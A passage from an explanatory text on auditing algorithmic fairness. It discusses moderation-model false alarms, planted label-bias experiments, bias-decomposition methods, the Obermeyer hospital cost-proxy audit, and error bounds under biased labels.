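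General-purpose language models seem mostly free of the fault that Dixon and colleagues studied. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems 318,750 positive sentences covering 125 groups, such as "All [group] are great people". When the sentence contained no slur, most systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, gave average hate scores below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's scores were above that even for praise of blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers, and exceeded 0.99 for praise of Ku Klux Klan members. One can't tell from these averages how many sentences a website would block.

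The systems disagreed sharply when a sentence used a slur to name the group. For praise containing racial slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to almost 1, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as disguised hate speech, and on that view the low scores are mistakes. If the speaker belongs to the group and is reclaiming the word, the high scores are false alarms. The sentence alone does not show who is speaking, a problem the tweet annotators also faced.

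Newer models still lean towards false alarms. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge about 7,800 texts that other language models had written and people had labelled. GPT-5-mini called 748 of the harmless texts hateful (about 18 percent) and 270 of the hateful texts harmless (about 7 percent). Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hateful texts found, was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for Black people, but 0.96 for Christians and 0.92 for men.

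F1 depends on how much of the text about each group is hateful, so part of this gap could exist even if error rates were the same for every group. In a newer collection by Becker and colleagues, the hateful share ranged from 38 to 53 percent across groups. With GPT-5-mini's overall error rates, that range would produce F1 scores between about 0.83 and 0.88, so its error rates probably differ by group. The F1 scores don't show whether the extra mistakes are false alarms or missed abuse.

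The dialect problem also persists in toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the classifier rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and gave it 8.8 times the score for "identity hate".

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two language models built for moderation, in eleven languages. They used pairs of sentences containing the same slur or swear word, one hateful and one harmless, such as an insult and "We fought hard for queer rights". In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters.

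An earlier study with the English sentences found that four classifiers correctly labelled only 18 to 40 percent of harmless reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues' explanation is that training data contain plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. Dixon and colleagues explained the false alarms about "gay" in much the same way.

False positives alone are not enough to judge a filter. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless sentences in one dataset, but it missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones. A filter that cannot process a language at all may flag nothing in it, which gives a false positive rate of zero. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handled worst could look like the one it treated most fairly.

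## Planting faults in data to see what errors reveal

Researchers could trace the false alarms triggered by the word "gay" because they had the training comments and could count how often the word appeared in them. An auditor often has only a table of errors and has to guess the cause. To find out how accurate such guesses can be, some researchers damage a dataset on purpose. They know which fault they planted, so they can see what errors it produces and whether a diagnostic tool finds it.

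### Missing people and wrong labels

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) experimented on seven datasets, comparing a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one in each. They used Adult twice, once by sex and once by marital status. The classifiers did not receive the group as an input. A positive label meant an outcome that helps a person, such as a high income, a good credit risk or no reoffending. In the medical images, it meant a disease, which a doctor should treat.

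The researchers varied three things:

- **Underrepresentation.** They kept only a share r of the disadvantaged group in the training data. The underrepresentation factor is u = 1 − r, so at u = 0.8 four-fifths of the group is missing.
- **Label bias.** They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. The flip factor is f = P(recorded as negative | truly positive, disadvantaged group).
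- **Proxies.** They measured how well a second classifier could predict the group from the other columns, using its AUC. To strengthen the proxies they added a column equal to s + v, where s is the group (0 or 1) and v is random noise. Less noise makes a stronger proxy. To weaken the proxies they deleted the column most correlated with the group, then the next, and so on.

They planted the faults in the training and tuning data but tested on an unaltered sample. The table gives true positive rates in percent (100 minus the false negative rate), averaged over ten training runs. The last column gives the AUC for predicting the group before any change to the proxies.

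| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No planted fault | Whole group missing | A fifth of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Advantaged group, no fault → all flipped | Proxy AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, women | 53 | 41 | 40 | 5 | 61 → 60 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 29 | 37 | 22 | 2 | 65 → 65 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 68 | 72 | 55 | 7 | 85 → 22 | 0.69 |
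| Crime rates, non-white communities | 57 | 63 | 50 | 18 | 90 → 85 | 0.98 |
| Folktables employment, non-white people | 79 | 78 | 77 | 66 | 83 → 75 | 0.68 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 82 | 85 | 78 | 54 | 89 → 79 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 44 | 39 | 40 | 3 | 46 → 52 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin photographs, very dark skin | 61 | 58 | 53 | 42 | 70 → 70 | 0.89 |

Removing four-fifths of the disadvantaged group changed no gap by more than about 3 percentage points. Removing the whole group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two cases, from 8 to 21 points between men and women on Adult and from 1 to 6 points on the NIH X-rays. Wrong labels had a much larger effect per record affected. Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels on Adult also widened the gap to 21 points, but it altered only about 0.7 percent of the training labels, while removing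 the women took away about a third of the data.

A likely explanation is that a model can learn from one group how education or working hours relate to income, then apply this to another group where the relationship is similar, whereas a model trained on wrong labels learns a false relationship. Women on Adult may be an exception because the dataset has a column that records people as "husband" or "wife", among other things, and a model trained only on men may never learn what "wife" implies about income.

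Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises underrepresentation in training data. Their conclusion holds only where patterns carry over between groups, as they mostly did in these datasets. They also removed people without regard to their characteristics, whereas real datasets may lack a particular kind of person, such as immigrants who borrow informally. The test samples had no planted faults, but they could still have faults of their own. The COMPAS labels, for instance, record arrests rather than offences.

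The researchers also combined the two faults. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether gave a smaller gap than including it. In most of these six, the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving anyone out. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest that developers with little reliable data on a group use that data for testing first, since nobody can measure error rates for people who are missing from the test set.

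### When a model can't tell the groups apart

On COMPAS, flipping every positive label left the racial gap almost unchanged, at 15 points instead of 17, because the classifier had become nearly useless for both races. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it predicted that 93 percent of Black defendants and 78 percent of white defendants would. A second type of model, a support vector classifier, predicted that all of them would reoffend, so its true positive rate was zero for both races and it satisfied equal opportunity exactly.

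The wrong labels hurt white defendants on COMPAS but hardly affected men on Adult. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain such differences with a formula for what a model learns about a person with characteristics x:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(a | x).

The prediction is an average of the rates in each group a, weighted by how likely someone with those characteristics is to belong to each group. Suppose 70 percent of people with certain characteristics are truly positive in both groups, but half of the disadvantaged group's positive labels are wrong, so that its recorded rate is 35 percent. With a threshold of 0.5, the result depends on what the model can infer about group membership:

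| | Score, advantaged group | Score, disadvantaged group | Positive decision for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model can tell the groups apart | 0.70 | 0.35 | advantaged group only |
| It can't, and 20% are disadvantaged | 0.63 | 0.63 | both groups |
| It can't, and 60% are disadvantaged | 0.49 | 0.49 | neither group |

COMPAS resembles the last row because its proxies for race were weak and about 60 percent of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data were Black. Folktables also had weak proxies, but only 11 percent of the people in it were non-white, so the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones and neither group lost much.

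Jones and Glocker tested the idea on eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a patient attribute, each time flipping a quarter of one group's positive labels. Where a classifier predicted the group with an AUC below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further the easier the group was to identify. Equal error rates are therefore poor evidence that the labels are sound, because the damage from wrong labels may not be confined to one group when the model cannot easily distinguish the groups.

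The threshold also matters. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms. The images came from three makes of scanner, which a model could tell apart perfectly. For one make at a time, the researchers relabelled 30 percent of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. They set the threshold so that the model would flag 10 percent of the images labelled not dense.

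Hologic scanners produced 89 percent of the images. When the wrong labels affected Hologic, the true positive rate for its images fell from 91.5 percent to 89.8 percent if the threshold was set using correct labels, and to 51.8 percent if it was set using biased ones. The model could still separate dense from non-dense tissue, but with biased labels the mislabelled dense images counted as false positives, so the threshold had to rise to keep the false positive rate at 10 percent. Correct labels helped much less when the fault affected Fujifilm, whose scanners produced 2.7 percent of the images. Its true positive rate fell from 92.3 to 75.0 percent even when the threshold was set using correct labels, because the threshold depended mostly on Hologic's images.

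A developer who finds a large gap like Hologic's may therefore be able to fix much of it without retraining the model, by using a modest set of correct labels to choose the threshold. For a small group that the model can identify, the developer probably needs to correct the training labels.

### The Data Bias Profile

Real datasets don't come with an untouched copy for comparison. Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, which a developer can calculate from the suspect data alone. It consists of the difference between the two groups' shares of the data, the proxy AUC, and a measure of possible label bias called the separation difference:

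SD = ½ × [(xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a)) + (AUCₐ − AUC_d)].

Here a is the advantaged group and d is the disadvantaged group. xAUC(a, d) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case from group a above a random negative case from group d, while AUCₐ and AUC_d make the same comparison within a single group. If wrong labels have lowered the disadvantaged group's scores, its positive cases will more often rank below the advantaged group's negative cases, and SD will rise.

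In tests with planted faults, each measure generally responded to the fault it was meant to detect and stayed fairly flat for the other two. The main exception was SD on COMPAS, which barely moved. The profile was also useful for choosing repairs. It showed strong proxies for marital status on Adult, where deleting the column most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates. On Folktables, where proxies were weak, deleting a column made almost no difference.

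However, a high SD does not prove that labels are wrong. In the earlier example of a court that knew everyone's exact risk, all the labels and scores were accurate. Yet if group 1 counts as the advantaged group, SD is about 0.15, because more of its members had high scores. On Adult, 45 percent of married people and 7 percent of unmarried people earn over $50,000, so SD could be high there even with perfect labels.

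Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that corrupted data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data that reflect real differences between groups. They give no cut-off for excessive bias and recommend using the profile to compare datasets. Jones and Glocker add that choosing any measure of bias means assuming a particular account of how the data arose.

### Noise, bias and variance

Even with correct labels, a classifier can do worse on one group for several reasons. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into three parts:

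error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the available information does not settle the outcome. Bias has a narrow meaning here. It is the error that arises when a type of model can't represent the true pattern, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Variance comes from the luck of the training sample, since a different sample would have produced a slightly different model. (FairTree's tests use the last two words for patterns in the errors of a single model.) The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

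|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the typical prediction is wrong, because an unusual training sample may then produce the right answer by luck.

A learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples n, can help to separate these parts. Chen and colleagues use curves of the form

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ.

The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The floor δ contains the noise and any bias that more data can't remove. Suppose α = 2 and β = 0.5, and group A has 10,000 examples and a floor of 10 percent. Its error is 10 + 2 = 12 percent. Group B's error is 20 percent, which could have any of these causes:

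| Group B | Error now | With 25 times as many examples | With a more flexible model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 examples, floor of 10% | 20% | 12% | 20% or worse |
| 10,000 examples, floor of 18% because the model is too simple | 20% | 18.4% | 12% |
| 10,000 examples, floor of 18% because information is missing | 20% | 18.4% | 20% |

More data would close the gap in the first row, and a better model would close it in the second. Neither would close it in the third, where the developer needs new information about group B, such as the results of another medical test. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the groups' expected errors without using new information or predicting less well than it could.

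The learning curve looks the same in the second and third rows. Trying another model can help tell these two cases apart, because noise doesn't depend on the model, so any change in the gap must come from bias or variance. But if one alternative model fails, another might still succeed. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that the best possible classifier is typically unavailable, so researchers often can't estimate noise or bias directly. Variance is easier to measure, by retraining the model on different samples.

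Chen and colleagues applied the method to real data. On the Adult dataset, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40 percent. Their curves suggested that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. Much of the gap in false negative rates came from managers and executives, among whom the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women and 16 percent of high-earning men. The researchers suggest recording those jobs in more detail.

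The researchers also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. The curves indicated that more notes would not help, so they recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

More data did help a model that predicted readers' ratings from the text of book reviews. Only 18 percent of the reviews were of books by women, and the average squared error was 0.36 for these reviews and 0.22 for reviews of books by men. When the researchers added reviews of women's books and kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Underrepresentation was therefore an important cause of the higher error here, unlike in most of the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. Reviewers may use different words about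 the two sets of books, in which case a model would learn less about one set from reviews of the other.

Chen and colleagues leave wrong labels out of their analysis. A learning curve may not reveal them, because it measures error against the recorded labels and can level off at a low value even if those labels are wrong.

### A diagnostic tool that fails without warning

Some tools also name a cause. One in *KAISEN*, a framework for auditing clinical risk models, attributes a disparity to either the model or the labels. *KAISEN* tested this tool on synthetic patients with 16 diseases, using three populations of 12,000 for each disease. One setting inflated the proxy columns for disadvantaged patients, so that the model misjudged their risk. In another, about 40 percent of uninsured patients' labels were made wrong, compared with 4 percent normally. The third setting, a control, had no planted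 fault.

The tool makes two measurements. It replaces a patient's proxy columns with values typical of another group and records how far the prediction moves. It also calculates the average difference between prediction and label in the affected group, minus the same average for everyone else. It then subtracts the control's results from both measurements and attributes the disparity to whichever has risen more. If neither has risen much, it reports no material disparity.

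| Condition | Blamed the model | Blamed the labels | Reported no disparity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model fault, correct proxy columns | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Label fault, correct proxy columns | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| No fault | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Both faults | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Model fault, wrong proxy columns | 0 | 12 | 36 |

The tool was right in all 144 cases in the first three rows. When both faults were present, it could identify only one, which varied between populations. When the developers gave it unrelated columns instead of the real proxies, it never found the model fault. It reported a clean result in 36 of 48 cases and pointed the auditor to the labels in the other 12, with no sign that anything was wrong.

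The perfect score also depended on the control, a matching population without the fault. A hospital has no such population, so its auditors would have to justify their choice of proxies and some substitute for the control before trusting the result.

A clean result from a significance test can mislead too, if the audit was small. For each attribute, the developers of *KAISEN* estimated the smallest gap in true positive rates that the audit would detect four times out of five:

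minimum detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of truly positive patients in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.3. The smallest age group had about 30 such patients, which gives a minimum of 33 percentage points. The largest error-rate gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the audit had little chance of detecting a gap of that size. For sex the minimum was 15 points and the gap 3. The observed gap was below the minimum for 12 of the 15 attributes.

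The largest gap, 70 points, was between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest combination had about three positive patients, and the developers had not planned a significance test for it. They recommend printing the minimum detectable gap beside each measured gap, so that readers can tell a reassuring result from an uninformative one.

### Finding wrong labels without correct ones

If wrong labels do so much damage, an auditor needs a way to find them when nobody has a correct set. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tried this with image segmentation, in which a model labels each pixel as part of an object or as background. They adapted a method called confident learning:

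1. Split the images into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model has seen the labels it will check.
2. For each class, set a confidence threshold equal to the average probability that the model gives that class on pixels with that label.
3. Flag a pixel if the model's prediction passes the threshold and contradicts the recorded label.
4. Divide the number of flagged pixels by the area that the label or the model assigns to the object, and compare the average between groups.

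The method also shows whether the recorded outlines tend to be too large or too small. The researchers tested it on 30,000 photographs of faces by shrinking the outlines in some of the women's pictures. With no planted errors, the suspected error rate for women was 3.1 percent. It rose to 9.3 percent when a quarter of the women's outlines had been shrunk and 15.0 percent when half had. The rate for men stayed near 3 percent, and the method correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

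The method fails when nearly all of a group's labels are wrong in the same way. The model then learns to predict smaller outlines for women, so its predictions match the faulty labels. Across all the photographs, the suspected error rate was 2.1 percent with no planted errors and 7.6 percent with half of the women's outlines wrong, but only 3.1 percent with all of them wrong.

An ordinary comparison of error rates was also misleading. Parikh and colleagues measured how well the predicted outlines overlapped with the recorded ones, then compared the gap in overlap between men and women with the true gap, which they could calculate from the original outlines.

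| Share of women's outlines that were wrong | Gap against recorded outlines | Gap against correct outlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 100% | about 3 points | 21.0 points |

An auditor with only the recorded outlines would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer as its treatment of women got worse.

The method also missed subtle errors. In microscope images of cells, where the faulty outlines were only about 4 percent too large, the suspected error rate for the affected group hardly changed. Existing differences between groups can also hide new errors. In photographs of skin lesions, the rate was already 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin before the researchers changed any labels, and this difference obscured the effect of the errors they added. Annotators may have outlined lesions on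 darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may be harder for a model to detect. The flagged pixels don't show which explanation is correct, but experts could redraw a sample of the outlines for both groups and compare them with the recorded ones.

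## A hospital risk score trained on the wrong outcome

Researchers deliberately shrank the outlines on women's photographs, and an audit could no longer detect the fault once the model had learned to draw outlines that were too small. A risk score widely used in American hospitals had a similar fault because its developer trained it to predict how much patients would cost, while hospitals used it to find the patients who most needed help.

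Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers could see this only because they had records of patients' health as well as their costs.

### Equal costs, unequal health

Many US health systems run care-management schemes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The schemes are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. The audited software uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital that supplied the data automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3 percent and prompted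 doctors to consider the scheme for others above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. They compared patients with equal scores:

| | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
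| Cost in the predicted year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Laboratory results and blood pressure readings agreed with the count of conditions. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

The costs, however, were nearly equal. The score was roughly calibrated for spending and, if anything, slightly underestimated Black patients' costs. Northpointe's defenders had offered the same kind of evidence for COMPAS. An auditor who could check the score only against costs would have had little reason to object. False positive and false negative rates might still have differed somewhat, since they depend on how costs are spread within each group. But rejecting a very sick patient who cost little would have counted as correct.

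Both comparisons can be true because the hospital spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' own attitudes. Whichever of these apply, a program that predicts cost accurately will give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient, so making its predictions of cost more accurate would not help.

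To estimate how many Black patients had missed out because of the score, the auditors simulated swapping patients across the cut-off. Whenever a white patient above it was healthier than a Black patient below it, the Black patient took the white patient's place, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A better score would probably raise it by less, because the swaps used the conditions that doctors recorded during the year being predicted, which aren't available when a score is calculated.

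Doctors also did little to correct the problem. The patients who entered the scheme were 19.2 percent Black. Enrolling the same share of patients at each level of the score, but choosing them at random, would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9 percent.

### How a wrong outcome hides errors

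An example shows why comparing error rates cannot detect this fault. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, including 200 who are sick. Doctors have diagnosed 180 of the sick people in group A and 100 in group B, and the records count everyone else as healthy. One classifier reproduces the records exactly. Another flags every sick person and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
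| Copy of the records: measured false negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Copy of the records: true false negative rate | 10% (20 of 200) | 50% (100 of 200) |
| Perfect classifier: measured false positive rate | 2.4% (20 of 820) | 11.1% (100 of 900) |
| Perfect classifier: true false positive rate | 0% | 0% |

The audit passes the classifier that misses half the sick people in group B. It accuses the perfect one of raising false alarms about them, and a developer who closed that gap would have to start missing them again. Annotators' mistakes about dialect had the same effect on audits of toxic-comment filters. (Outcomes that are missing altogether raise a separate problem, which Amsterdam met when it tried to build a fair welfare check.)

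### Cost as a measurement of need

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms attributed to algorithms are failures of measurement. "Need for care" is a construct, the social scientists' term for something that can't be observed directly. A developer has to operationalise it by choosing observable quantities to stand for it and assuming some relationship between those quantities and the construct. Here the developer assumed that patients who need more care cost more. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state such assumptions and test them before anyone relies on the score.

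Several tests borrowed from psychology and political science would have caught the problem. A measure has content validity if it captures the construct and nothing else, but cost also reflects access to care. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't track things it shouldn't. Only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, although large racial disparities in health might lead one to expect a larger share. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that weren't used to build it. Cost fails here too, because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. Computer scientists usually evaluate a model by checking its predictions on new patients instead, and the score would have passed that test.

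*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more pessimistic, claiming that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That check tests whether cost measures use, whereas Jacobs and Wallach's tests examine whether it measures need, so the two articles disagree more about what counts as a conventional check than about cost. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, more modestly proposes that a dataset's documentation flag any label that is a proxy, and gives the use of cost for need as an example. Such a flag is easy to add, but somebody still has to find out how far the proxy is wrong.

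### Checking against other outcomes

The auditors avoided the problem by linking the scores to health records. A blood test result doesn't depend on what the hospital spent on the patient, so they could use it to check the cost label.

However, these measures depend partly on access to care, because a chronic condition is counted only if someone diagnoses it and a laboratory result exists only if someone orders the test. Black patients in the sample made 4.31 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.94 for white patients. If Black patients also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health was larger than the audit reported. The scheme could also have distorted the comparison by improving the health of people with high scores, but Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks that ruled out a large effect.

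An auditor without a trusted measure of health can still compare several imperfect ones. Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
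| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own outcome and tolerably on the others, so a developer could defend any of them on accuracy. Yet the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. The auditor can conclude from such a large difference that the choice of outcome matters, but not which outcome is right.

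The comparison also assumes that at least one outcome doesn't share the others' bias. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with any other score trained on arrests, which would reassure an auditor for no good reason. Total and avoidable cost might likewise have agreed if Black patients had lacked access to emergency rooms as well as to specialists.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tries to choose between outcomes by measuring how hard each group's data are for a model to learn. Among patients at high predicted risk, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure when the outcome was total cost. When the outcome was chronic conditions, the interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so there may have been no difference. These results agree with the original audit. But groups' data can be unequally hard to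 learn for reasons unrelated to wrong labels, and the racial differences remained significant among patients at lower risk. The measure is more useful for flagging a possible problem with an outcome than for ruling one out.

### Bounding the error in the labels

An auditor may have only one outcome but some idea of how often it is wrong. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, work out what the true error rates could then be. They assume that every recorded positive is real and that some true positives are missing from the records. Take a group with P recorded positives and N recorded negatives. The classifier misses FN of the first and flags FP of the second. If h of the recorded negatives are really positive, then

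FN/(P + h) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + h)/(P + h),

(FP − h)/(N − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP/(N − h).

Both rates are lowest if the classifier flagged all the hidden positives, and highest if it flagged none of them. (If h is larger than FP, the lower limit of the false positive rate is zero.)

In the copied-records example above, the range is a single value. The classifier flags nobody recorded as healthy, so it must have missed every hidden case, and its actual false negative rate is h/(P + h). An auditor who suspects that 50 sick people in group B went undiagnosed can infer a false negative rate of 33 percent for that group, even though the audit measured zero.

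Fogliato and colleagues applied their bounds to COMPAS, where the label is arrest and the hidden positives are people who reoffended without being arrested. They asked what would follow if white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but escaped arrest more often. By ProPublica's counts, this would mean that about 296 white defendants reoffended without being arrested.

| | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, possible range |
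| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 4% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

Whoever the hidden reoffenders were, neither white error rate can equal the corresponding Black rate. The gaps would probably be wider than ProPublica reported. If COMPAS predicts reoffending at all, it should have flagged more than 23 percent of the hidden white reoffenders, which would put the true white false positive rate below 23 percent. Under these assumptions, differences in recorded base rates therefore can't fully explain ProPublica's result.

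Northpointe's evidence is easier to overturn. If as few as 20 hidden white reoffenders all had a score of 8, COMPAS would fail a standard test of calibration. That is an extreme case, but when Fogliato and colleagues limited how many could share one score, the number rose only to 30. Bias in the labels can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. A score they built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overstate white offenders' risk, but it could have been calibrated if police had missed just 6.9 percent of white reoffenders and caught every Black reoffender.

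These results assume that nobody was wrongly arrested and that police caught every Black reoffender. Fogliato and colleagues call both assumptions implausible but make them to keep the mathematics simple. The second matters for the table. If a further tenth of each group had reoffended unnoticed, and COMPAS had flagged all the hidden Black reoffenders and none of the hidden white ones, the false positive rates would be about 31 percent for Black defendants and 37 percent for white defendants, reversing the gap. That pattern is hard to believe, but the arrest data can't rule it out.

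*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) shows that under a stronger assumption, the false negative rate measured on the records is exactly right. The assumption is that labels go missing at random within each group, whatever a person's other characteristics, so that the recorded positives are a fair sample of all the positives. It fails completely in the example with groups A and B, where the classifier catches every recorded patient and misses every unrecorded one. It is also doubtful for hospital patients, because those who rarely see a doctor have few claims for the score to use and few costs for it to predict.

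Fawkes and colleagues also automated the calculation. The auditor draws a diagram of which variables affect the recorded label and sets a limit on how many labels may be wrong, and a program finds the best and worst cases. Of the 14 standard fairness datasets they examined, 69 percent used a proxy as the outcome. On the Adult census data, they took a classifier trained to meet equalized odds and allowed up to 5 percent of labels to be wrong and 5 percent of people to be missing. In the worst case, the gap was the largest that the measure permits. Selection rates were the most robust measure, as expected, since they ignore labels, and predictive values were the most fragile. Worst cases may be very unlikely, so bounds this wide are mainly a reason for an auditor to find out more about the labels.

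### Re-examining a sample

The most direct way to learn more is to get correct labels for some of the cases. In the example, an auditor could randomly pick 200 people recorded as healthy from each group and have doctors examine them. The auditor would expect about 5 of the 200 to be sick in group A and 22 in group B. Scaled up, those findings imply that the copied records miss roughly 5 to 21 percent of the sick in group A and 40 to 59 percent in group B. These 400 examinations would be enough to expose a fault that could not be found by auditing the 2,000 records alone.

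The method depends on the new labels being right and the sample representing everyone recorded as negative. If doctors re-examined only patients with high scores, they would overlook the people the score had missed. If the same doctors read the same notes again, they might repeat their mistakes. Software can flag suspicious labels for review, but Parikh and colleagues advise treating its results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of how many labels are wrong. Some outcomes, such as unsolved crimes, cannot be re-examined.

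### When extra predictors make decisions worse

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is a proxy. Developers usually assume that more information will either help or have no effect.

Suppose two people have three past arrests each, but police catch half of all offences where the first lives and a quarter where the second lives. The first has probably committed 6 offences and the second 12. If both then move halfway back towards an average of 8, they will go on to commit 7 and 10 offences, so the first can expect 3.5 new arrests and the second 2.5. A model that uses neighbourhood predicts arrests better than one that doesn't, but it ranks the two people in the wrong order for offences. The model without neighbourhood gives them the same score, which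 is less wrong.

In general, adding a predictor changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

V − 2C.

V is how much the new predictions vary among people who are alike on all the other predictors, and C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome within such groups. If the labels are correct, C equals V, so the change is −V and adding a predictor never does harm. The same holds if the label errors are pure noise, unrelated to any predictor, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove. With a biased label, C can be less than half of V or even negative, as in the example, and adding the predictor then does harm.

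They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 predictors to forecast cost, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. However many places the program had, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. Past cost predicts future cost very well, but much of the information it adds beyond a patient's diagnoses seems to be about access to care.

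A developer who has to use a bad label may therefore be able to improve both accuracy and fairness by leaving out some inputs, but it is harder to know which ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check the two health models against a measure of health. They had no record of true offending for 25,918 people arrested for felonies, so they simulated it. Police data can't show whether people arrested in heavily policed areas are more or less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. In the simulation, leaving out neighbourhood helped if they were less likely to reoffend and did harm if they were sufficiently more likely to.

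### After the label changed

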